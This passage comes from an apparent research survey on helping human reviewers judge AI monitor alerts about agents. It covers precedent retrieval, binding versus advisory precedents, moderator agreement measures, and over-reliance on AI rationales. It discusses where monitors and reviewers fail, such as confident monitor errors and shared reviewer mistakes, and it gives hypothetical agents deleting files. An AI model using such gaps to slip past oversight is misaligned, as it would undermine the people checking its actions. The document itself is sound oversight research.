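So identical alerts explain few of the original mistakes. But the researchers then built a better system, AIDA, which missed only seven attacks, including the three duplicates. Once an agent investigates properly, indistinguishable alerts can make up a large share of its remaining mistakes. The test also counts only exact matches, so many more attack alerts may differ from harmless ones only in trivial ways.

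A better similarity measure can't solve this problem. Two identical inputs have identical embeddings and SHAP values, so the nearest neighbour of one of these attack alerts may match it exactly but have been harmless. The formula that replaced the fraud analyst would make the problem worse, because it gives an identical neighbour a very large weight. Suppose an attack alert has one identical harmless neighbour, whose distance the system sets to 0.01 to avoid dividing by zero, and 19 attack neighbours at a distance of 1. The formula puts the chance of an attack at 19/119, or 16%, although 95% of the neighbours were attacks.

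If the case file contains identical alerts with both outcomes, seeing examples of both would at least show the reviewer that the alert alone isn't enough to decide the case. Some reviewers may find this hard to use. In interviews for *EUCA* (2021), a study of explanations for people without technical training, participants were easily confused when similar examples had different predictions.

### Evidence from outside the alert

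When two alerts look the same, telling them apart requires information from outside the alerts. In a second test, AIDA missed one request from a sweep in which the attacker tried many web addresses to see which existed. AIDA searched for the address in that request, but the address appeared only once, so the search returned only the original alert, and AIDA closed it. A search for other requests from the same source could have exposed the sweep. A more similar past alert would have been less useful, because a single failed request could just as easily come from someone mistyping an address.

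The five original agents missed attacks 602 times, and in 211 of those cases (35%) their searches had returned no records. One agent closed 98.6% of attack alerts when it found no records and 30.3% when it found some. Part of this gap may exist because attacks that leave few traces are harder to recognise anyway. But the agents also seem to have treated an empty search as evidence that nothing was wrong, so further searches did not reliably help.

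AIDA may close an alert only if it has positive evidence of a harmless cause or has searched thoroughly enough. It averaged 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one. AIDA also uses separate agents to challenge the first conclusion and make the final decision. On a subset of 300 alerts, the agent that gathers the evidence caught 92.6% of attacks on its own, the same share as the full system. The other agents mainly reduced false alarms.

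These results don't show that evidence is always more useful than precedents. In this sample, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules that never fired on harmless activity. A reviewer who knew this could have escalated every alert from those rules and caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. AIDA caught 96.9% with 12 false alarms. The rules are unlikely to be this accurate on a working network, where web errors have many innocent causes. The reviewer would also need cases from before the attack began to know how accurate the rules were.

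Searching for evidence should matter most when analysts have confirmed some past alerts of the same kind and dismissed others. Tsegai and colleagues note that some alerts stay ambiguous until someone checks facts about the organisation, such as an account's role or a record of approved maintenance. If a past case shows that an analyst closed a similar alert because the maintenance log explained it, the next reviewer knows to check that log, whether or not it leads to the same decision.

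## Reddit comments: precedents that bind the decision

Researchers have measured how similar past cases affect people's decisions in content moderation, but not in fraud review. In *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023), people marked which past cases applied to a new comment, and a simple count of the marked cases settled the decision. In four of five groups, the result matched the group's own decisions 16 to 23 percentage points more often than when people worked from written rules. The same people also gave their own decisions after reading the cases, but in those four groups these were not significantly better than decisions made with written rules. This suggests that only displaying precedents on a screen may not improve reviewers' decisions.

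### Retrieve, mark, count

Chen and Zhang borrowed the idea from courts, where past judgments guide new ones. They described a first version in 2023 and published the experiment with five groups in 2025. The method has three steps:

1. The system turns the new comment into an embedding and retrieves the 15 past comments with the highest cosine similarity, each with the group's decision on it.
2. The participant reads each past case and marks whether it applies to the new comment.
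3. The system counts the decisions on the marked cases, and the most common one becomes the decision on the new comment. If two decisions tie, the closest marked case settles it. If the participant marked nothing, the closest of all 15 does.

Suppose a comment advertises a chat server for players of a game, and the participant marks five past adverts as precedents that apply. If moderators removed three of those and kept two, the system removes the new comment, even if the participant sees no harm in it. This makes the precedents binding. In all the displays discussed so far, they were advisory, because people read the cases and then made their own decisions.

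### Five groups

Thirty-five Reddit users decided whether to keep or remove comments from a community they visited. The communities were r/Games, r/Coronavirus and r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask whether they behaved badly in a personal conflict. Another 60 people, from the crowd-work site Prolific, rated the toxicity of social media posts on a scale from 1 to 5. All 60 had seen toxic posts, and Chen and Zhang split them by whether they had also been the target of one.

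Each participant judged ten items using either the 15 past cases or a list of written rules. For the Reddit comments, the right answer was what the moderators had done. For toxicity, it was the average rating from earlier raters with the same experience of toxic posts, rounded to a whole number. The table compares each way of using the cases with the written rules.

| Group | Count of marked cases | Participant's own decision |
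|---|---|---|
| r/Games | +16.0 points (p = 0.029) | no significant difference (p = 0.266) |
| r/Coronavirus | +23.3 points (p = 0.045) | no significant difference (p = 0.458) |
| r/AmItheAsshole | +3.3 points (p = 0.721) | +20.0 points (p = 0.020) |
| Toxicity, never targeted | +16.7 points (p = 0.010) | no significant difference (p = 0.635) |
| Toxicity, targeted | +19.1 points (p = 0.019) | no significant difference (p = 0.360) |

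The samples are small. The r/Coronavirus result comes from one batch of ten comments, with a target of three people per condition, so 23.3 points is about seven decisions out of 30. After a standard correction for running five tests, the smallest p-value in the middle column would be borderline and the others would not be significant.

The four gains are indeed all in the same direction, and the language model GPT-4 Turbo produced similar ones. It judged whether each past case was relevant, one at a time, and the system counted the results as before. This was more accurate than the same model working from written rules, by 20.8 to 32.9 points in the same four groups. In r/AmItheAsshole the gain was 10.6 points, which could be due to chance.

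The 2023 version, with 156 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, found smaller gains of 9.6 and 10.9 points on two tasks. It also measured reviewer consistency with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when everyone agrees and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Kappa was 0.131 and 0.328 with binding precedents and below zero with rules. Some of this agreement comes from the method itself, because everyone judging a comment saw the same past cases. For example, if moderators had removed 12 of 15 retrieved comments, two people who marked cases at random would nearly always both reach "remove".

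### Reading the cases was not enough

The participants who gave their own decisions had just read all 15 cases and marked the ones that applied, so they had the same information the counting rule uses. They must sometimes have marked cases that favored one decision and then made the other. A person can agree that a removed comment resembles the new one and still think the moderators were too strict, an opinion that the counting rule doesn't include.

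The income study also hinted at this. A fixed rule based on the AI's record on the two neighbours would have been right more often than the participants who saw that record. People may be fairly good at recognising which cases matter but worse at giving them enough weight.

A company that shows reviewers precedents without requiring them to follow them is using the version that brought no significant gain in four groups. However, Chen and Zhang tested each version against written rules, not against the other version, so the difference between the two could be smaller than the table suggests. They also did not compare either version with working unaided, so advisory cases may still be better than no help.

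In r/AmItheAsshole, people did much better when they decided for themselves. Chen and Zhang point out that this community is permissive and its moderators tend to be lenient even with doubtful comments. Participants may have picked up that leniency from the cases and applied it where their marked cases pointed towards removal. This is a guess, and with 30 comments in the group, the reversal could also be due to chance.

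Binding precedents would be risky for alerts about agents. In the "customer_exports" example, a count of similar deletions wouldn't reflect that the agent had created the directory itself at step 12. A milder version would have reviewers mark which precedents apply, show them what the count implies, and ask for a reason if they disagree. Chen and Zhang did not test anything like this, so it's unclear how much of the gain would remain.

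### Agreement with past decisions

The participants never saw an AI verdict, so the experiment can't show whether precedents help people resist a wrong one. They also saw no feature attributions or rationale. The participants were ordinary members of the communities, whereas other researchers have studied working moderators.

The definition of accuracy matters more, because it favours precedents. The past cases and the right answers came from the same moderators or the same kind of rater. If the moderators of r/Games had been wrongly removing a certain kind of joke, the counting rule would have removed more of those jokes, and the removals would have counted as accurate.

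The toxicity task favored the cases in two other ways. First, Chen and Zhang used one list of rules for both groups of raters, while each group's cases carried that group's own ratings. Second, the right answers were averages. If three raters give a post 1, 2 and 5, the average rounds to 3, so all three would have counted as wrong. The ratings on the past cases were also averages, so a count of them is likely to be closer to the right answer than one person's honest opinion. This could explain part of the gap between the counting rule and people's own decisions.

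Matching the group is a reasonable goal for a community that wants consistent moderation. Alerts about agents usually raise a question of fact, such as whether anyone lost data, so the benefit of binding precedents would depend on how carefully the outcomes in the case file were checked. If the file holds reviewers' hurried decisions instead of confirmed outcomes, counting them carries their mistakes into new decisions.

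### How many cases to retrieve

To see whether fewer cases would be enough, Chen and Zhang recounted the same marks using only the nearest 1, 3, 5 or 10 cases. They found no consistent relationship between the number of cases and accuracy, and no significant difference between one number and the next. Accuracy tended to level off, at about three cases for the toxicity raters who had never been targets and about five for r/Coronavirus, but in r/Games it was still improving at ten.

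With one or three cases, accuracy was erratic. One reason is that so few cases may all have the wrong decision, and then no choice of marks can lead to the right one. With a single case, its decision applies whether or not the person marks it, because the rule for unmarked sets selects the same case.

The recount is valid only if people would have marked the nearest three cases the same way without seeing the other twelve, and they may not have. More cases also mean more work. A participant who judged ten comments had to make 150 marks, and the whole session took 30 to 45 minutes. A reviewer could not read 15 full agent transcripts for every alert, so each case would have to be a short summary.

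### When cases add to written rules

Chen and Zhang's participants had either rules or cases, but a reviewer would normally have both. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tests two automated moderators, Jev and Laya, with rules, with cases and with both. The cases were the five most similar past decisions. Jev and Laya are System One Models, which take ordinary language as input but return a choice, a probability or a score instead of text.

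One test used pairs of Reddit comments in which one comment had broken a named rule of its community. Another used sentences that Facebook's hate-speech policy either allows or prohibits under one of 41 headings. The model had to identify the rule a comment broke or correctly classify the comment as breaking none.

| Right answers | Rules alone | Rules and cases | Cases alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, six large Reddit communities | 52.7% | 65.1% | 72.5% |
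| Jev, all Reddit communities | 48.4% | 53.6% | 58.3% |
| Jev, Facebook policy | 29.4% | 51.6% | 50.9% |
| Laya, six large Reddit communities | 38.1% | 36.7% | 46.9% |
| Laya, all Reddit communities | 35.8% | 37.1% | 47.3% |
| Laya, Facebook policy | 6.2% | 15.5% | 22.6% |

The last column misleadingly suggests that rules hurt performance. With cases alone, the model could choose only among the rules that appeared in the retrieved cases, plus "no rules broken". This made the question easier but made some violations impossible to name. Across all the Reddit communities, Jev named the broken rule for 26.5% of violations with cases alone, compared with 43.9% with rules and cases. Its overall score was higher with cases alone because it correctly cleared 90% of the innocent comments. A system that cleared every comment would have scored 50%.

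The first two columns give the fair comparison because the available answers are the same in both. Adding cases to the full rules improved Jev's score by 12.35, 5.20 and 22.20 points. For the six large communities, the gain was about the same when the cases came only from a separate training set. Laya's score fell by 1.4 points in one Reddit test and rose by 1.4 in the other. It rose by about nine points on the Facebook policy, but from a very low starting score.

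Mazzoni and Failla also give results for 27 kinds of Reddit rule, which suggest when cases are useful. In six kinds, such as rules on civility and on staying on topic, the retrieved cases included the right rule for more than 40% of violations. Adding cases to the rules improved Jev's score for these kinds by an average of 5.5 points. In eleven other kinds, including rules against piracy and reposts, the cases included the right rule less than 20% of the time, and the average gain was 1.6 points. Both averages weight each kind of rule equally, though many of the kinds are small. A new form of misbehaviour by an agent would have no close precedent, so reviewers would have to rely on the written policy.

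On the Facebook policy, most of the useful information seems to have come from the similar cases. When the researchers replaced the policy names with arbitrary codes and gave no descriptions, Jev still chose correctly 52.5% of the time when shown similar cases, far above its 29.4% with the full written rules. A few examples of how people have applied 41 overlapping descriptions can make it much easier to choose among them.

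Cases didn't always help a model tell good content from bad. In a test on offensive tweets, the chance that Jev scored a random offensive tweet above a random inoffensive one rose from 79% to 82% with labelled cases. For Laya, the chance fell from 80% to 70%, and Laya called many more tweets offensive. The cases shifted Laya's criterion, as the marked squares did in the bird experiment, but here they also made the model worse at telling offensive tweets from inoffensive ones.

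Jev's stated confidence could help a company decide which of its choices to send to human reviewers. On posts from the social network Bluesky, with similar cases supplied, Jev gave a confidence of at least 0.8 for 72% of its choices. It was right on 94% of those and about 67% of the rest. A reviewer who checked the less confident choices would find far more mistakes per hour than one who sampled at random.

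### Letting the cases vote

If much of the benefit comes from counting similar cases, a company can remove the person from most decisions. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for Xiaohongshu (RedNote), a Chinese social network. A model first writes a structured description of each post, which includes its main claim, topic, style and six to eight passages copied word for word. The copied passages matter because a summary can omit the phrase that made a post hostile. The system then embeds the description and retrieves the 16 nearest cases from a library of 40,000.

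Each case in the library has its own similarity threshold τ. A retrieved case gets a vote only if its similarity s to the new post is at least that high:

case i votes for its label if sᵢ ≥ τᵢ

The label with the most votes wins, and average similarity breaks ties. Cases whose risk is only implied have higher thresholds, so their votes count only for very similar posts. If nine of the 16 cases qualify, with five labelled "medium risk" and four labelled "safe", the post is labelled "medium risk". If no case qualifies, the post goes to a human reviewer, which is sensible for content without precedent.

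Lu and colleagues tested the system on posts about conflict between men and women, which expert moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. They then revised the policy to exempt some kinds of post, such as legal education and factual accounts of one individual. The revision changed the correct label for 10,000 of the 50,000 posts. For each system, the table shows the share of posts labelled correctly at each level, averaged over the four levels.

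| System | Original policy | Revised policy |
|---|---|---|
| Vote by past cases, labels updated | 83.9% | 82.8% |
| Class-RAG (trained classifier shown policy and cases) | 78.6% | 66.1% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 76.6% | 65.6% |
| Language model shown cases, labels not updated | 64.9% | 53.8% |
| Language model shown policy only | 49.8% | 46.1% |

Under the original policy, the voting system was right 19 points more often than the language model that was shown cases, though both started from the same library. As in Chen and Zhang's result, a decision computed from the cases beat one made by a reader of them. Better retrieval may account for some of the gap. In a simpler test with two labels, replacing the structured descriptions with ordinary summaries lowered the voting system's score on the same measure by 13 to 14 points.

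More votes helped up to a point. The system recognised 76% of safe posts with four cases voting, 88% with 16, and about the same share with 24. The size of the library mattered more. Cutting it from 40,000 cases to 1,000 lowered the average share of correct labels from 83.6% to 60.7%.

An unbalanced or repetitive library of past cases could be a serious problem for agent monitoring. When the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, the share of correct labels at the level with the worst results fell from 76.6% to 51.4%. When three-quarters of the library belonged to clusters of nearly identical cases, a combined measure of precision and recall fell from 83.8% to 69.5%. A company's file of agent alerts would probably have both problems, because it would contain very few confirmed harmful actions and many copies of the same false alarm.

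### After the policy changes

A precedent becomes outdated when the policy behind its label changes. Suppose a system labels 84% of posts correctly, and a new policy changes the right label for 20% of posts. If the system keeps applying the old policy, it will correctly label about 84% of the 80% whose labels didn't change, or 67% of all posts, plus a few of the others by accident. By the same rough arithmetic, Class-RAG would score 63% and the fine-tuned model 61%. Their actual scores were only a little higher, so both seem to have kept applying mostly the old policy.

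The voting system lost only about one point because the experiment supplied new labels for all the affected cases. The result shows how well the method can work after a complete update, but the experiment didn't test how well a company would find every case that needs a new label. Lu and colleagues propose that moderators search the library with typical examples and keywords, inspect the cases they find, and record each change of label. Nobody has to retrain a model, but if the changes were spread evenly, about 8,000 of the 40,000 cases would have needed new labels.

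Showing the current policy beside outdated cases may not be enough. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave language models a written policy, a refund request or other claim, and three similar past cases, and told them to apply the policy. The researchers chose requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, their main test model, had sometimes approved and sometimes denied when it saw no past cases.

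In one example, a customer wanted a refund for a game after an update removed its advertised co-operative mode. The customer had played for three hours, past the two-hour limit for automatic refunds, so the decision was discretionary. DeepSeek did not approve the refund in any of six attempts when the three past cases were labelled "deny". When the researchers changed only those labels to "approve", it approved the refund in all six.

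Across 65 such requests, changing the labels from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 41.7 points and GPT-5.6 Luna's by 32.7. The effect depended heavily on how closely the cases resembled the request. When they were variants of a different request under the same policy, DeepSeek's approval rate rose by only 9 points. So the closest precedents, which a good search puts first, also do the most damage when their labels are wrong.

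The facts of the cases had the opposite effect. With the labels hidden, DeepSeek approved requests 26.2 percentage points less often when they were shown with cases that deserved approval than with cases that deserved denial. The requests may have looked weak next to strong ones. The effect was about as large on requests that human judges would have approved (24.6 points) as on those they would have denied (23.3), so it was not just a correction towards the right answer. A human reviewer might likewise find a doubtful alert more suspicious next to plainly harmless cases, but Yao and colleagues tested only models.

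The researchers also tried having a second model decide each past case again from its facts before it was shown, and replaced the stored label with the new decision. When a quarter of the stored labels were wrong at random, the wrong ones moved DeepSeek's decisions by 18.3 points. When the wrong labels were concentrated among the cases that the search ranked highest, the shift was 40.2 points. Replacing the labels cut both shifts to below ten points. However, the second model also made mistakes. On the measure the researchers had planned to use, which counts those mistakes, the repair removed only an estimated 31% to 50% of the shift, short of their 70% goal.

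A policy change probably resembles the concentrated errors more than the random ones. It makes the labels on many similar cases wrong at once, and the search returns those cases whenever a new item like them arrives. If a company starts to let coding agents delete files they created themselves, an alert about such a deletion would bring up several old cases labelled as violations. The facts in those cases, such as who created the files and whether anyone lost data, would still be true. If the case file stores these facts separately from the policy label and records the date of the policy, the company can correct the label without investigating the incident again.

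## Professional moderators: explanations, speed and consistency between reviewers

Chen and Zhang's participants were Reddit users and crowd workers rather than professional moderators, who decide hundreds of cases a day. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the few experiments with professionals. Detailed highlighting made moderators at Snapchat 7.4% faster, with no measurable change in their accuracy. The experiment did not include past cases. Moderation teams have also worked for years on getting reviewers to agree with each other, and precedents may help more with that than with catching a monitor's mistakes.

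### Twenty-five moderators at Snapchat

All 25 moderators had reviewed abusive language before, and none were new hires. Each judged whether 2,400 English posts, split into three blocks of 800, broke the platform's policy. In one block, they saw only the post. In another, they also saw the policy rule that the post had supposedly broken. Calabrese and colleagues call this a generic explanation, because the same text would accompany any post said to break that rule. In the remaining block, they saw structured explanations, which highlighted phrases in the post and labelled each phrase's role, such as "target" or "dehumanizing comparison". The order of the blocks varied between moderators.

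| | Generic explanations | Structured explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Change in time per post | +0.02 s (p = 0.94) | −1.34 s (p < 0.001) |
| Moderators who got faster | 20% | 36% |
| Moderators who got slower | 28% | 12% |
| Used the explanations consistently | 8% | 60% |
| Looked at them only when in doubt | 80% | 32% |
| Ignored them | 12% | 8% |

At about 18 seconds per post, structured explanations saved moderators roughly 18 minutes over 800 posts. In a later survey, 84% preferred structured explanations. The three moderators who were slower with structured explanations had all seen them in their first block. Nearly half of the moderators said the posts differed from their usual work, so they were probably slower in the first block, whatever it contained, because they were still getting used to the material.

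The structured explanations look like feature attributions, but human annotators produced them. Calabrese and colleagues avoided computer-generated explanations because the best available model was wrong too often. The result therefore shows the effect of good highlighting, and a real monitor's highlighting could be worse.

The researchers tested wrong explanations. In each block, 10% of the posts did not break the policy. When these posts came with an explanation, it gave a false reason for removing them, so they were in effect false alerts. In one, a woman quoted an insult about women to reject it. The correct annotation marked her rejection, and the wrong one left it out. Another 10% of the posts did break the policy but had faulty explanations. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy, overall or within these two groups.

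That result is more encouraging than the income study's, where people with highlights caught about half as many of the AI's mistakes as they had alone. But only the false alerts test for over-reliance, because when a post did break the policy, a moderator who believed the faulty explanation would still have made the right decision. Calabrese and colleagues also don't say how large a drop in accuracy their data could rule out. They scored the moderators against crowd workers' labels, although platforms normally treat moderators' decisions as the standard, so some recorded errors may be errors in the labels.

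The posts were also short. A moderator who reads the whole post will see the woman's rejection even if the display doesn't mark it, but a hurried reviewer of a 200-step agent session may never reach the evidence that clears the agent.

### Why faster is not better calibrated

Because 90% of the posts broke the policy, a moderator could have upheld every alert after a two-second glance and been right 90% of the time. That moderator would have worked about nine times as fast as the average moderator and caught none of the false alerts. Without explanations, the most accurate moderator in the experiment was right 92% of the time.

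Reviewer calibration is how closely a reviewer's trust in a verdict tracks the chance that the verdict is right. A well-calibrated reviewer might speed up when the explanation fits the post and slow down when it doesn't. Calabrese and colleagues don't report decision times separately for right and wrong explanations, so we can't tell whether the moderators did this. The moderators could have saved the 1.34 seconds by finding the relevant phrase sooner or by reading less of the post.

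UK rules treat speed and accuracy as separate goals. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, says in its *draft illegal content codes of practice for user to user services* that large or riskier platforms should set a target for each and balance the two. Ofcom's codes came into force in March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United Kingdom*.

### How teams check their reviewers

The simplest way to check a reviewer's decision is to have someone else decide the same item. In *Hard Questions*, Silver (2018) wrote that Facebook, which then had 7,500 content reviewers, audited a sample of their decisions each week and regularly audited the auditors too. Some teams routinely assign items to two reviewers. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026) describes a review process for farming advice in which two people independently score 20% of the answers.

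Double review finds disagreements, but it can't find mistakes that both reviewers make. To find those, a team needs items with known answers. In a method the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA) calls "reverse quality sampling", the team sends items it has already decided carefully through the normal queue. TSPA's *Content Moderation Quality Assurance* warns that these items must look exactly like ordinary work, and that old items may not resemble what reviewers now see. It also explains that shared mistakes can arise when, for example, one office doesn't properly receive a training update.

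*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of known answers in more detail. Subject experts label the items and settle any disputes. A model looks for content unlike anything already in the set, so that the experts can focus on new kinds of case. When the policy changes, the experts relabel the existing items, and Pinterest compares the old and new labels to see the effect of the change.

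Pinterest's figures also suggest that reviewers often make the same mistakes. On adult content, a majority vote of three reviewers found 4.0 percentage points more of the violating items than a single reviewer did. Tian and colleagues don't publish the single reviewer's rate, but it can't have been above 77.4%, because one language model beat it by 22.6 points. If the reviewers' mistakes had been independent, a majority of three would have gained nearly ten points at a rate of 77.4%, and more than four points at any rate between about 58% and 77%. The reviewers must therefore often have missed the same violations, unless single reviewers were missing more than two-fifths of them.

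Extra reviews also cost money, so some systems request them selectively. Facebook (2020) described CLARA, which estimates how often each reviewer makes each kind of mistake and requests another review only when its confidence in the decision so far is low. CLARA used up to 20% fewer reviews than a majority vote. But it infers the right answer largely from the reviewers' own labels, so it would probably treat a mistake that nearly everyone makes as correct.

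Teams then discuss the cases they disagreed on. Facebook's reviewers had weekly check-ins with policy experts. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes a process in which a senior expert settles each disputed item, and the team rewrites a standard if people keep disagreeing about it.

Some evidence suggests this kind of feedback works. In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), seven reviewers judged about 400 items each, went through a calibration round and then judged about 400 more. Six moved closer to the known answers, by 0.8 to 7.8 points, and one moved 0.9 points further away. The study had no comparison group, so practice may explain some of the average 3.8-point gain.

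### Cohen's kappa

Two reviewers who dismiss nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither reads the alerts. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of alerts on which the two reviewers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each upholds an alert. Suppose two reviewers judge the same 100 alerts. Both uphold 30, both dismiss 50, and each upholds another 10 that the other dismisses, so they agree on 80%. Each upholds 40% of the alerts, so by chance they would agree on 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 52%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58.

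Now suppose they uphold the same 40 alerts and dismiss the same 60. Kappa is 1, the highest possible value. But in 15 of the 40, an agent deleted scratch files that it had created, and both reviewers are wrong on all 15 because they believe that any deletion without permission is a violation. Double review would never reveal this, because the two never disagree. Tian and colleagues recommend different remedies for disagreement and for shared errors. Disagreement may mean that the policy is unclear or the training ineffective, while reviewers who agree on wrong answers have probably misunderstood the policy in the same way and need retraining on that point.

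Kappa is also hard to interpret when one answer is much more common than the other. In *Legal Guidance in the Wild* (2026), two reviewers checked a machine's labels on 200 conversations. On one question they agreed 96.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.927. On another they agreed 94.9% of the time, but kappa was only 0.561. They marked the machine's label as correct in 94% of their judgements on that question, so they would have agreed about 89% of the time by chance. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, call this the "kappa paradox" and warn against comparing kappa values between studies. Reviews of alerts about agents could easily show this paradox, because reviewers may uphold very few of the alerts.

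High agreement can also come from everyone following the same suggestion. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowd workers label the themes in excerpts from community discussions, some with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions didn't make workers faster, but did make them more confident and moved their labels towards the model's. Grading the model against those labels raised its score significantly.

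This could make the file of past cases misleading. If the "confirmed" outcomes come from reviewers who had already seen the monitor's verdict, the monitor will seem to have been right more often than it was, and later reviewers who see those cases will trust its alerts too much.

### Sending disputed cases to a panel

Moderators on the same team disagree more often than they may realise. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) cites two audits of Reddit communities in which pairs of moderators disagreed on 13% and 23% of comments. Yet five of the eight moderators interviewed for the paper thought disagreements were rare. One pointed out that moderators seldom know about each other's decisions.

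Koshy and colleagues built Venire to find these hidden disagreements without sending every case to several people. It works as follows:

1. A language model trained on past decisions predicts how each member of the team would judge a comment.
2. A moderator makes a decision, and can look at the predictions first.
3. Venire suggests a panel if it expects at least 80% of the team to disagree with that decision, or if it expects no side to reach 70%.
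4. If the moderator starts a panel, the others vote without seeing which way earlier votes went, and the majority decides.

The researchers simulated the idea on two sets of comments that several people had already judged. They counted a decision as consistent if it matched the majority of raters. In the first set, which had five toxicity ratings for each of 107,620 comments, sending just over 30% of cases to a panel was about as good as sending all of them. The second set was more realistic. Crowd workers applied a rule against rudeness from the debating community r/ChangeMyView, and the model learned from only 3,280 comments with one decision each. In this set, about 60% of cases had to go to a panel.

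Both results came from the most successful way of choosing comments, which was to pick those where the first decision conflicted with the majority the model predicted. Picking the comments that seemed most likely to divide people hardly improved consistency. If a team is almost evenly split, another vote is almost as likely to come from the minority as from the majority.

Venire was also not very good at predicting which comments would divide people. In the second set, the model and human raters who tried the same task were each right 62% of the time about whether raters would largely agree. But Koshy and colleagues' figures imply that raters did largely agree on about 61% of the comments, so always predicting agreement would have been nearly as accurate.

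Six moderators from other communities then tried Venire while thinking aloud, as if they had just joined r/ChangeMyView. All six started panels when they felt unsure. Five said they considered a panel when the model disagreed with them, and four took its agreement as a reason not to start one. Three said the predictions didn't sway their view of a comment. But one said that if they were unsure and the model seemed certain, they would probably go with the model. Koshy and colleagues acknowledge that moderators may be biased without noticing. None of these studies used Venire on a live community, so they don't show how much work it would save.

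### Which of the two precedents can improve

Koshy and colleagues describe their task as purely subjective, with no correct answer beyond what the moderators prefer. But alerts about agents usually have a factual answer, and if most reviewers get it wrong, a panel will give the wrong answer more consistently than a single reviewer would.

Precedents will probably make reviewers more consistent, because people who see the same past cases have the same examples to compare against. Binding precedents increased agreement in Chen and Zhang's 2023 experiment. The effect is probably weaker when reviewers can ignore the cases. It may also weaken as the case file grows, because two reviewers who see the same alert six months apart could get different precedents.

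For better calibration, reviewers need to learn when the monitor tends to be wrong, so each precedent has to show the monitor's verdict beside an independently established outcome. Even then, precedents may not help in every case. In the income study, they didn't help people catch the AI's mistakes when it had been right about both neighbouring cases.

A company that measures only agreement could therefore introduce precedents, see kappa rise and not notice that its reviewers were all repeating the same errors from the case file. To check for this, the company could mix known true and false alerts into the queue, show precedents on a random half of each, and compare how often reviewers uphold the true alerts and dismiss the false ones with and without precedents.

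## Fact-checking AI answers: written rationales against evidence alone

A monitor built on a language model can write a rationale for every alert at almost no extra cost, so reviewers will probably see rationales more often than any other kind of explanation. In the largest test of such rationales, which involved fact-checking, researchers at Google DeepMind found that people caught fewer of an AI's mistakes when they saw its reasoning and judgement. Showing them only the quotations it had collected did not have this effect. Most other experiments had similar results. The clear exception is a test of logical reasoning in which rationales helped people a great deal, probably because readers could check them against the question.

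### Routing by confidence

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. The task was to judge whether each sentence was accurate. Three trained fact-checkers had judged every sentence, and the majority answer counted as correct.

The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the researchers had trained for this task. It works as follows:

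1. It splits the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searches the web for anything that supports or contradicts each claim.
3. It selects the most relevant quotations, word for word.
4. It explains whether each claim is accurate, citing the quotations.
5. It judges the whole sentence, which is accurate only if every claim is.

The researchers ran the model 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and used the most common judgement as the AI's answer. The AI's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that produced that answer. For example, if 33 runs remain and 20 of them produce "accurate", the AI's answer is "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61.

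The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Online workers, who could search the web but had no AI help, were right on 75.1% individually and 80.6% by majority vote. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the majority vote, still below the AI's score.) But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues used the human majority for those 280 sentences and the AI's judgement for the rest. This combination was right on 89.3% of all sentences, significantly more than the AI alone.

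The gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences they scored it on. The combined system also accepted every mistake the AI made on the 1,638 sentences it was more confident about, which came to about 125. Even perfect human judgement on the other 280 would therefore have raised overall accuracy to only 93.5%. A company that sends reviewers only its monitor's uncertain verdicts would likewise miss the confident errors, unless reviewers also checked a sample of the confident verdicts.

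### Nine ways to show the AI's work

Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. They compared a group with no assistance to nine groups that each saw a different part of the AI's output. The groups averaged about 72 people. The table shows how often people were right about the 280 sentences. Where it gives no percentage, it shows how the display compared to having no assistance.

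| Display | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations and reasoning, no judgement | better | no significant difference |
| Judgement alone | better | no significant difference |
| Judgement and confidence | better | worse (p = 0.042) |
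| Quotations, reasoning and judgement | 86% | worse (p < 0.001) |
| Quotations, reasoning, judgement and confidence | 84% | worse (p < 0.001) |
| Two full outputs that argue for opposite answers | no significant difference | no significant difference |

People over-relied on the AI's judgement when it came with reasoning or a confidence score. When they saw quotations, reasoning and the judgement, their overall accuracy was 69.8%, which implies that they were right only about 45% of the time when the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy improved significantly only when people saw the quotations alone, rising from 67.3% to 73.3% (p = 0.023). That improvement would not be significant after a strict correction for nine comparisons, so the evidence that rationales cause over-reliance is stronger than the evidence that quotations help.

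Quotations alone mostly helped people tell the AI's right judgements from its wrong ones, whereas the full output, which added reasoning and a judgement, mostly made them readier to agree. With no assistance, people had a d′ (their ability to tell right judgements from wrong ones) of 0.85 and a c (lower when they are readier to agree) of −0.13. With quotations alone, d′ rose to 1.18 and c moved only to −0.23. With the full output, d′ was about 0.95 and c about −0.60.

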